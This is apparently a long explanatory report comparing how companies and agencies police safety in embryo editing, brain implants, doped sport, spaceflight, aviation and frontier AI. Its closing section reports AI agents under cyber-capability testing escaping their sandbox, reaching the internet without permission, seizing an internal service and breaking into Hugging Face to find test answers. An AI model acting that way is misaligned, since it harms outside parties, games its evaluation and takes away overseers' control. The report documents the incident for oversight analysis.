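In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a company, later called Manhattan Genomics, that would try to edit embryos in the United States. Tie told NPR (2025) that it would work "in the light, with transparency". Two others, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio, attracted attention the same year. Preventive raised nearly $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. That figure comes from 凤凰网's *OpenAI奥尔特曼参投，“设计婴儿”是一门怎样的生意？*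 (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, which also describes where most of the companies stood that October:

| Company | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Preventive | Still studying whether embryo editing can be safe |
| Manhattan Genomics | Closed after its founders disagreed about where to run the business |
| Bootstrap Bio | Closed in late 2025 after it failed to raise more money |
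| Origin Genomics | Founded by Tie in March 2026; testing its technology on cells in New York |
| Nucleus Genomics | Sells embryo screening for $9,999, pays for editing research at Columbia University and hopes to sell editing later |

Federal law doesn't forbid companies to edit embryos in a dish with private money. However, Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that a rider on congressional spending bills stops the FDA from considering trials with edited embryos, which in effect makes it illegal to start a pregnancy with one. The rider is about 100 words long and must be renewed each year, as Congress has done for about a decade. Manhattan Genomics openly campaigned to change it. A separate provision bars federal funding for research on human embryos, which leaves much of the field to private investors and means that no federal funder can impose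 safety conditions.

Patent licences provide another check. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, licenses two newer and more precise forms of CRISPR and forbids licensees from using them to alter the human germline (eggs, sperm and embryos). Non-profit institutions do not need a written licence to use the tools for internal research, so the restriction falls mainly on companies.

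Preventive has also set itself limits, promising to publish all its findings and to avoid clinical trials until the technology is proven safe (Business Standard, 2025). It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. But Preventive itself decides what counts as proof, and proof will be hard to get. CRISPR may change some of an embryo's cells and miss others, and a clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing. If 10 cells in a 100-cell embryo carry a mistake and the clinic tests five, it has a 58% chance of missing all of them.

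Very few couples need embryo editing to avoid passing on a disease. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can make several embryos by IVF and choose a healthy one. Researchers who examined 19 disorders in 2019 estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Companies have suggested that editing could eventually cost about $5,000 an embryo, so a dozen edited embryos would bring in $60,000 a year. Even at $2 million each, the price of some existing gene therapies, they would bring in $24 million, less than Preventive has already raised. Sub-Saharan Africa may have thousands of couples whose embryos would all inherit sickle cell disease, but few of them could pay much.

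Companies therefore have a financial reason to look beyond these couples. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, thinks doctors could reasonably extend editing to couples with few healthy embryos, if it proves safe. Others want to go much further. Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, argued at a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that germline modification was "Only for Enhancement" and that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. Scientists doubt that editing could raise intelligence much, since it depends on many genes and on a child's environment. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, makes a medical case instead, arguing that treating an adult who is already ill usually can't reverse the damage (Piquard, 2026, *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*).

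### Neuralink and the FDA

Neuralink, co-founded by Elon Musk, makes an implant that sits in the skull and records brain activity through fine, flexible threads. Software turns the signals into commands that let a paralysed person control a computer. This use is medical, but Musk has long said he eventually wants healthy people to use such implants too.

A company that wants to test a high-risk implant on people in the United States needs approval from the FDA and an ethics board. It has to submit its laboratory and animal results and explain how it will make the device. During the trial, it must report unexpected serious harms within ten working days of learning of them, and the FDA can withdraw its approval. To sell the implant, the company needs further approval, usually based on a larger "pivotal" trial.

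The FDA refused Neuralink's first application to run a trial in 2022. Its reviewers worried about the battery, about threads moving to other parts of the brain and about whether surgeons could remove the device without damaging tissue. The agency normally keeps such decisions confidential, and the public learned of this one only in 2023, when current and former employees described it to reporters. The FDA allowed a trial in May 2023, after Neuralink did more work on the problems.

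Noland Arbaugh, paralysed in a diving accident, received Neuralink's first human implant in January 2024. By his account, about 85% of the implant's threads pulled out of his brain tissue within weeks. Neuralink changed its software, and he regained much of his control over the computer. Surgeons later placed the threads deeper in the second patient. Neuralink livestreamed Arbaugh playing chess in March but didn't disclose the problem until May. People familiar with the matter then told reporters that threads had also retracted in animals and that the FDA had known of the risk. The FDA could make Neuralink report and correct the failure, but the public learned of it only when the company chose to disclose it.

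Neuralink's treatment of animals had already drawn complaints. Records seen by reporters in 2022 suggested that it had killed about 1,500 animals since 2018, and employees blamed pressure from Musk for rushed and botched experiments. In one case, staff put implants of the wrong size in 25 pigs. The US Department of Agriculture told Congress in 2023 that its inspections had found no violations beyond an earlier incident that Neuralink had itself reported. But the rules the inspectors checked don't forbid killing animals in experiments, and they leave much of the supervision to a committee that the company appoints. In June 2023, after the FDA had approved human trials, its inspectors found gaps in quality control at Neuralink's California animal laboratory.

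In February 2025 the government dismissed about 20 people from the FDA office that reviews brain implants, including some who worked on Neuralink, while Musk was leading its cost-cutting programme. The agency soon asked some to come back. There is no public evidence that the dismissals changed a decision about Neuralink, but few companies have an owner with that kind of influence over their regulator.

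On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the FDA had approved its first pivotal trial, LINK, which may enrol people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that causes progressive paralysis. Silverman reported in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company had by then worked with more than 30 participants. The announcement gave no enrolment target. The company plans to follow participants for 24 months, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026). If none of 30 people suffers a particular complication, its true rate could still be almost 10%, so a larger trial is needed. A commentator, The Drey Dossier, complained in December that Neuralink still hadn't published a promised peer-reviewed paper on its human results. Without one, a volunteer has to rely heavily on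 the company and the FDA to explain the risks.

### The Enhanced Games

The Enhanced Games is a commercial competition that lets athletes take drugs banned in other sports. Its founder, the Australian businessman Aron D'Souza, argued that many elite athletes already dope in secret, so open use under medical supervision would be safer and more honest. There is some evidence that secret doping is common. Rolf Ulrich and colleagues surveyed competitors at the 2011 world athletics championships, using a method in which chance determined whether each person answered a question about doping or a harmless one, so no answer could incriminate anyone. They estimated that about 44% had doped in the past year, while drug tests usually catch 1–2% of athletes. Careless answers may have inflated the estimate.

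The company promised heart scans and blood tests and said it would allow only drugs approved by the FDA. But the FDA approves drugs to treat medical conditions, and its approval doesn't mean a healthy sprinter can safely combine several at high doses. The World Anti-Doping Agency called the event "dangerous and irresponsible". Doctors worry especially about steroids, which can damage the heart and reduce fertility. A Danish study published in 2024 found that men caught using steroids in gyms died at almost three times the rate of similar men. Those men had mostly used drugs without supervision, so the study doesn't measure the risk of the company's approach, but it suggests that doctors need to follow the athletes for years.

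In February 2025 the Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev swam 50 metres freestyle for the company in 20.89 seconds, 0.02 seconds faster than the world record at the time, and won $1 million. He had taken drugs and wore a type of swimsuit that the sport has banned since 2010, so nobody can tell how much the drugs helped. The company scheduled its first full competition for May 2026 in Las Vegas, with swimming, sprinting and weightlifting. It offered $250,000 to the winner of each event and allowed athletes to compete without drugs.

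A competition with a few dozen athletes can reveal little about rare injuries, however well the company monitors them. The company appointed the medical and scientific commissions that it called independent. It also sells testosterone and other treatments to the public, so it has a commercial interest in its athletes looking healthy. Useful medical data would include every athlete's drugs and doses, the results for those who dropped out, and health checks years later, all open to researchers the company didn't choose.

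Sports bodies couldn't stop the event, but they could deter people from joining it. In June 2025 World Aquatics, which governs international swimming, adopted a rule that lets it exclude anyone who takes part in or supports such competitions. The company behind the event sued World Aquatics and two other organisations for $800 million, and a federal judge dismissed the case that November. Unlike the East German girls who thought their pills were vitamins, the event's athletes are adults who know they are taking drugs and can say no. Their choice is freer than a soldier's, although a large prize can tempt someone with little other income to accept a risk that doctors can't yet measure.

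### Looking for looser rules

Bootstrap Bio co-founder Chase Denecke expected that early customers for embryo editing might be couples who travelled to countries with permissive IVF rules. Bootstrap considered holding trials in Honduras. According to Undark, Denecke mentioned testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a Honduran economic zone known for loosely regulating clinical studies. Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Tie's new company, Origin Genomics, says it will operate only in the United States.

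Investors have a reason to prefer companies that move quickly. Berry estimated that a well-funded team could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Three professional societies for gene and cell therapy estimated in 2025 that understanding the risks would take "much more than a decade" and proposed a ten-year moratorium. Venture capital funds typically aim to return their investors' money in about ten years. Even a company with responsible founders would therefore struggle to satisfy an ordinary fund if it followed the societies' timetable.

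So far, though, investors have done about as much to slow embryo editing as to speed it up. Bootstrap closed because it couldn't find enough investors. Will Harborne, a partner at LongGame Ventures, said ethical problems made the firm unwilling to invest in the field for now. But this restraint may not last, because a few rich supporters can finance a small laboratory, and a successful birth abroad might persuade others to invest.

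Foreign rules matter less for brain implants than for embryo editing. Neuralink has run a trial in the United Arab Emirates, but it can't sell its device in the United States, probably its most valuable market, without the FDA's approval. An embryo-editing company could avoid the FDA more easily, because its customers can fly to a clinic abroad and come home pregnant. Congress could make it a crime for Americans to do this, but prosecuting new parents would be unpopular and might discourage them from telling a doctor that their child had been edited. Punishing the companies and clinicians who arrange the procedure would be more practical, at least when they have staff or money in the United States.

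### Refusing and suing

The right to sue a company gives trial volunteers and patients limited protection. FDA rules forbid researchers from asking volunteers to sign away their right to sue for negligence, as He Jiankui's consent form tried to do for some risks. But the rules don't require the company to pay for injuries. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that once the FDA has fully approved a high-risk device, patients generally can't sue under state law over an unsafe design. They can still sue if the company broke the FDA's requirements. So if the FDA approves Neuralink's implant for sale, users will depend even more on how well the agency reviewed it.

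Customers also need the company to stay in business. Second Sight, an American company, sold retinal implants that gave blind people some artificial vision, then stopped making them and nearly collapsed in 2020. More than 350 people had received its implants, and some later found that nobody could repair or upgrade them. They had consented freely and could in principle sue, but that did not give them a source of spare parts. A regulator could require implant companies to set aside money for long-term support, as nuclear regulators require reactor owners to do for decommissioning.

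Even so, an adult who buys an implant or is paid to take a drug is better protected than Stanley was, as long as the company is honest about the risks. An edited child lacks this protection because the child can't refuse, and any mistake may pass to the child's own children. Hank Greely, a bioethicist at Stanford University, told Stein that when companies "move fast and break things" in reproduction, they are harming babies.

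Defenders of embryo editing reasonably ask why it should be treated differently from other serious medical decisions parents make for their children. A child who would otherwise inherit a fatal disease might well be grateful. The argument is much weaker for enhancement, where a healthy child takes on the risk for a trait the parents want. Parents may also feel pressured to edit. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, thinks many would do so reluctantly because other families were doing it. He gave the example of a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and feels obliged to change a future child's skin colour.

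An edited child could also have trouble suing. Most American states reject "wrongful life" claims, in which a child argues that a doctor's negligence led to a birth that should not have happened. A court might treat damage to an existing embryo differently, but the child would have to find out about the editing and prove that it caused an illness. China has kept the names of He Jiankui's three edited children secret, which protects them from publicity but also prevents outside scientists from checking whether the experiment harmed them.

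## Spacecraft and airliners: NASA and Boeing

Harm from an enhancement product can go unnoticed for years, but a crash is public, and governments usually investigate it in detail. Readers can therefore use official inquiries to compare NASA, the US space agency, closely with Boeing, a company that makes airliners and spacecraft. Fourteen astronauts died in NASA's two space shuttle accidents, and 346 people died in two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX.

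### The Challenger launch

Each shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in sections. Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. On 28 January 1986 a joint in Challenger's right booster leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

NASA had chosen Thiokol in 1973 mainly because it was cheap, although evaluators ranked its design last of four. In 1977 a test showed that pressure made the joint open when it should have closed. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center wrote memos calling the design unacceptable, but investigators found no reply. Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight in 1981. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA and Thiokol responded to such damage by increasing the amount they considered acceptable.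 After worse damage in 1985, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a formal constraint on launches and then waived it six times in a row. The senior officials who approved launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

The forecast for Challenger's launch was below freezing, and Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time. On the coldest previous launch, with O-rings at 53°F (12°C), a lot of soot had got past the first seal. On a conference call the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol advised NASA not to launch below that temperature. One NASA official said he was "appalled", and Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion, in which one of them told the head of engineering to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Half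 an hour later they recommended launching. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that the managers had overruled their engineers "to accommodate a major customer".

Thiokol normally had to prove that a launch was safe, but that night its staff found themselves trying to prove that it was unsafe, and they didn't have the data to do so. Someone pointed out that a launch at 75°F had also let soot through, but this argument considered only flights with damage. All four earlier flights with joints at 63°F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of about 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of damage on all four of the coldest flights would have been less than 1%. NASA and Thiokol already had the figures needed to calculate this.

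Engineers at Thiokol, a private company, tried to stop the launch, but officials at NASA, a public agency, pressed the company to go ahead. The pressure was more effective because Thiokol depended on NASA's money.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying Challenger as a case of misconduct and expected to find "amoral, calculating managers", according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The records changed her mind, because they showed managers consistently following NASA's procedures. In a 1996 book she called the problem the normalisation of deviance, meaning that people gradually come to accept departures from a safety standard as normal. Her chapter in a history volume published by NASA (2006) describes how this happened:

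1. Engineers found damage that the design didn't allow, calculated that the joint could tolerate more, and approved the next flight. This set a precedent.
2. Later warnings were ambiguous. A flight with damage might be followed by one without, and severe damage in unusual cold seemed unlikely to happen again.
3. Damage became so common that it looked like a sign that the machine was working as expected.
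4. Senior managers depended on the engineers' conclusions, so they didn't see how serious the problem was.

Each safe landing also made NASA more confident, but the landings were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Even if every launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the shuttle would have had a 38% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely.

Vaughan's theory explains the years of tolerated damage better than it explains the final evening, when engineers recognised the danger and said so. She argues that managers were still following habit when they demanded numbers, as they always did. That may be true, but Mulloy and his boss also chose not to tell the officials above them about the dispute. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit.

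### Columbia

In January 2003 a large piece of insulating foam came off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing another seven astronauts.

The design didn't allow foam to hit the shuttle either, but foam had damaged the heat-resistant tiles so often that NASA treated it as a maintenance problem. A large piece had hit a booster in October 2002, and managers had put off the deadline for a fix until after Columbia's flight. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked the Defense Department for pictures of the wing. Managers cancelled the request and apologised to the department because the engineers hadn't used the proper channels. The managers told the engineers to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures, which was hard to do without seeing the wing. The engineers had to rely on a computer model that had been calibrated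 with debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) concluded that NASA had never fixed the organisational causes of the 1986 Challenger accident. NASA had created a safety office at its headquarters after that accident, but without the direct authority the earlier inquiry had recommended. Safety staff still got their funding from the programme they were checking. The shuttle's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. NASA cut safety staff, left more of their work to contractors, and had one person holding at least three safety jobs at once.

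NASA made no profit from launching Columbia, but it had promised to deliver part of the International Space Station by February 2004 and depended on Congress for its budget. Linda Ham, who chaired the team that decided the foam was not a danger, was also due to manage the next shuttle launch, which an investigation might have delayed. Political deadlines and tight budgets can therefore push a public agency to take risks with safety, much as shareholders can push a company.

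The Board, which had studied Rickover's naval reactor programme as a model, recommended an independent engineering authority that alone could waive technical requirements and would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, after 135 flights and two disasters.

### The 737 MAX and delegated certification

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design, and each finished plane needs its own airworthiness certificate. The FAA has long delegated part of this work to manufacturers' employees. Since 2009 a unit of Boeing employees has checked designs on the FAA's behalf, though Boeing manages and pays them. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all this work itself.

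The 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner from the 1960s. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly it without expensive simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if its pilots needed that training. But the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down.

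At first MCAS activated only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and needed signals from two kinds of sensor. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, let it move the tail's stabiliser about four times as far, and made it rely on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. The FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to know didn't learn about this change and let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

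Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a false activation within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its own pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew this and didn't tell the agency, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

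On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air MAX caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the plane crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. FAA analysts estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The agency told pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 MCAS contributed to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which killed 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day, two days before the United States did.

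The House report, written by staff of the committee's Democratic majority, blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". An expert committee appointed by the transport secretary had defended delegation earlier that year. That defence had some merit, because even a regulator that did every check itself would have depended on Boeing for information about MCAS. But delegation made it easier for Boeing to withhold that information, because the people who were supposed to represent the FAA depended on Boeing for their careers.

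### From the 2020 law to the return of delegation

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires the FAA to approve the employees whom manufacturers choose to act on the agency's behalf, and it penalises managers who interfere with their work. It also requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and gives their staff whistleblower protection. The new requirements significantly prolonged the review of the MAX 7, the smallest version, according to AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026). The FAA certified it in August 2026 and cleared the MAX 10, the largest, in October, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

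In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA over MCAS. They agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company improved its compliance and paid $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. Two days before the three years were up, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in mid-air. Nobody died. The Justice Department later decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. In 2025 the department dropped the prosecution in return for $1.1 billion in penalties, compensation and safety spending. A jury had already acquitted the only individual charged, a former Boeing pilot.

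Federal investigators found that Boeing workers had removed the Alaska panel for a repair and put it back without its four bolts, and that nobody had recorded the work. The FAA had issued every MAX's airworthiness certificate itself since 2019, so delegation can't explain why the plane left the factory without the bolts. A final inspection was unlikely to reveal that they were missing, because the cabin wall covered the place where they belonged.

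In July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue these certificates for all its 737 MAX and 787 planes. Boeing and government inspectors had taken weekly turns doing the final checks since the previous September, and their findings were similar (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). That is only modest evidence that Boeing's checks are reliable, since the FAA's own certification had missed the bolts. The agency's head, Bryan Bedford, said the change would let inspectors focus on finding defects earlier in production, when they would be more likely to notice a missing bolt. The FAA had also limited production to 38 MAX jets a month after the panel failure, and had raised the limit to 47 by summer 2026.

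### Two companies working for NASA

After NASA retired the shuttle, it had to buy seats on Russian spacecraft. In 2014 it hired Boeing and SpaceX to develop capsules and fly astronauts to the space station. NASA had reimbursed Thiokol's costs and added a fee, but the new contracts set fixed prices, so the companies had to pay for any overruns.

| | Boeing's Starliner | SpaceX's Crew Dragon |
|---|---|---|
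| Maximum contract value in 2014 | $4.2 billion | $2.6 billion |
| First orbital test without a crew | 2019; failed to reach the station | 2019; docked successfully |
| First flight with a crew | 2024; returned without its crew | 2020; successful |
| Regular crew flights | None by February 2026 | Since November 2020 |

After Starliner's failure in 2019, NASA said it would interview Boeing staff at all levels about workplace culture. NASA therefore had reason to worry more than four years before it put astronauts aboard. In June 2024, several thrusters failed as Starliner approached the space station with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, and the capsule temporarily could not manoeuvre fully. It docked safely, but NASA sent it home without them. The astronauts had expected to stay for one or two weeks, but returned in a SpaceX capsule after nine months.

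NASA published its investigation in February 2026 and put the flight in its most serious category of mishap, alongside the two shuttle disasters. NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, admitted that the agency's wish to have two suppliers had influenced engineering and operational decisions. According to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure*, investigators thought that Boeing had supervised its subcontractors poorly and that NASA's "hands-off contract approach" had left the agency knowing too little about the capsule. Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026) quotes Isaacman as saying that more than 30 launch attempts had also caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue".

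Outsiders can't check all of this. The Space Review found many details blacked out in the 312-page report, particularly in the sections on the causes of the thruster failures and helium leaks. NASA said it had removed material only where the law or Boeing required it. Boeing's trade secrets therefore limited what people could learn about a publicly funded spacecraft.

SpaceX and Boeing were both private companies with the same customer and the same type of contract, so private ownership can't explain why SpaceX's capsule worked so much better than Boeing's. SpaceX had already flown cargo capsules to the space station for years, and it made more of its own parts. NASA may also have watched SpaceX more closely. In 2020 a NASA manager, Steve Stich, suggested that the agency had paid less attention to Boeing because its methods were more familiar.

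The fixed price doesn't explain the gap either, because it gave both companies a reason to save money on anything NASA wouldn't notice, as in Hart and colleagues' model. But poor engineering turned out to be expensive for Boeing, which has lost more than $2 billion on Starliner. NASA's threat to reject the capsule was also weak, because without Starliner the agency would have only one American supplier.

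It is too early to say how safe SpaceX's capsule is. By February 2026 it had carried people into orbit about 20 times, fewer than the shuttle had before the Challenger accident.

### Why airline travel became so safe

Commercial flying has become much safer over the same decades. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a colleague estimated in 2024 that passengers worldwide faced a 1 in 350,000 risk of death each time they boarded a plane in 1968–77, and a 1 in 13.7 million risk in 2018–22. The risk fell by a factor of almost 40, even though the later period includes the MAX crash in Ethiopia. Private manufacturers built nearly all the planes, which were flown by both private and state-owned airlines.

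Better engines, navigation and pilot training account for much of this, and nobody can say exactly how much is due to how the industry learns from accidents. But aviation has two systems for learning that the shuttle programme lacked or used badly.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every American airline crash. It has been separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since it was founded in 1967 and fully independent since 1975. It can't fine or ground anyone, but it publishes its findings and recommendations, and because it doesn't approve aircraft, it has no such decisions of its own to defend. In the Alaska Airlines case it faulted the FAA's oversight as well as Boeing. International rules say that investigations are meant to prevent accidents, not assign blame, and American law keeps the NTSB's conclusions about causes out of lawsuits for damages.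 The NTSB relies on manufacturers for technical help, which gives them some influence. Shuttle accidents also got strong inquiries, but only after astronauts had died, and the inquiries then disbanded.

The other arrangement is protected reporting. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The FAA responded by creating a confidential reporting system for the whole industry, and NASA took it over in 1976 because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them.

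Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, where analysts remove names before sharing the reports. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. Reports of accidents and crimes are not protected. People have submitted more than two million reports. Todd La Porte, one of the researchers behind high-reliability theory, thinks that to stay safe, organisations need outside "watchers" and need to reward people for reporting errors rather than blame them. NASA provided both for pilots, but staff on its own shuttle programme rarely used the system for reporting hazards.

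The Lion Air crash shows what can happen when a warning isn't passed on. The day before, the same plane had the same fault with a different crew, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them switch off the motor that MCAS was using. Their report to the mechanics left out important details, including how they had regained control, and the next crew didn't know what to do.

Airlines also have far more flights to learn from, with tens of millions a year compared with the shuttle's 135 in total. But the data improves safety only if someone acts on it. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. According to the NTSB, the FAA's records contained more than 15,000 cases since late 2021 of helicopters and airliners coming close to each other near the airport, but the FAA had not moved the helicopter route.

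## How frontier AI companies have policed themselves

Boeing needs a certificate from the FAA before one of its airliners can carry passengers. Until recently, an American AI company needed nobody's permission to train or release a more powerful model. The companies judged the danger themselves, using rules they had written.

Each company sets out its main rules in a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published the first in September 2023. Another 11 companies have since published their own, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on the frameworks for their own rules.

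### How a safety framework works

Most frameworks follow the same steps:

1. **Thresholds.** The company decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers a model that could significantly help someone with an ordinary science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
2. **Tests.** Staff test new models for these abilities. They may switch off some safeguards first, because a model that refuses to answer a question may still know the answer.
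3. **Safeguards.** If a model reaches a threshold, the company adds protections. These include filters that block dangerous requests and better security for the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy.
4. **A decision.** Senior people decide whether the company has done enough to release the model or, for the worst dangers, to go on developing it.

A threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research doubles the pace of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If a company's effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would mean growing it 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. The company also has to judge how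 much of the acceleration came from AI and how much from hiring more people or buying more chips, and that judgment is easy to dispute.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, AI that evades human control |
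| What a threshold triggers | Safeguards the company has planned, described in public risk reports | "High": safeguards before release. "Critical": safeguards during development too | A written argument that release is safe |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior executives, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | An internal governance body |
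| If rivals are less careful | Anthropic promises only its own plan, not the stricter measures it recommends for the industry | OpenAI may relax its requirements | Google treats its measures as recommendations for the whole industry |

At all three companies, the people who can halt work are executives, directors or staff of the company that would profit from continuing it. Anthropic has a policy that protects employees who report breaches of its framework, but those reports also go to the company.

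### Promises dropped and promises kept

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its policy commitment to keep the risk from its models acceptably low whatever other companies did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

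The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. GovAI thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest than to keep commitments on paper that it wouldn't follow. Both are right, because a promise that a company would break under pressure is worth little, but letting it lapse when rivals are careless removes its protection in a race, when people need it most.

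Anthropic had loosened its rules before. In May 2025, eight days before it switched on stricter security for a new model, it decided that this level of security didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders. But it applied the protections even though it hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold. It has also met some of its newer goals. It published a long *Risk Report* (2026) in August. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, almost three months early, though Anthropic itself judged whether the system was good enough.

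In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It broke up the team less than a year later, and former staff told reporters that the team never received that share. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its safety framework tracks and allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without them. But it paused some of its work in August 2026 after a model reached the framework's "Critical" threshold.

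Google was one of 16 companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks and be open about how they applied them. It published its framework on time. But in March 2025 it gave the public access to a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that it called experimental, several weeks before it published a safety report on the model. British members of parliament later accused Google of breaking its promise.

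The promises companies kept were mostly about reports and research projects, while the ones they weakened would have limited what they could build or how fast they could build it. OpenAI's pause is the main exception.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got out of their isolated test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

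OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives most of the dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alarm led staff to the agents, but those on call decided that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service, and staff found that agents had taken control of it |
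| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests after fixing the weaknesses it had found |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 July | An alarm alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own systems |
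| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence, and OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own model had caused it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that Hugging Face knew at the time that AI agents were responsible, but not which model they used. OpenAI started investigating because of an alarm about the agents' attack on its own network, so it might have taken much longer to find out if they hadn't attacked that network. Similarly, the Army's laboratory at Dugway learned from a private company in Maryland that it was shipping live anthrax.

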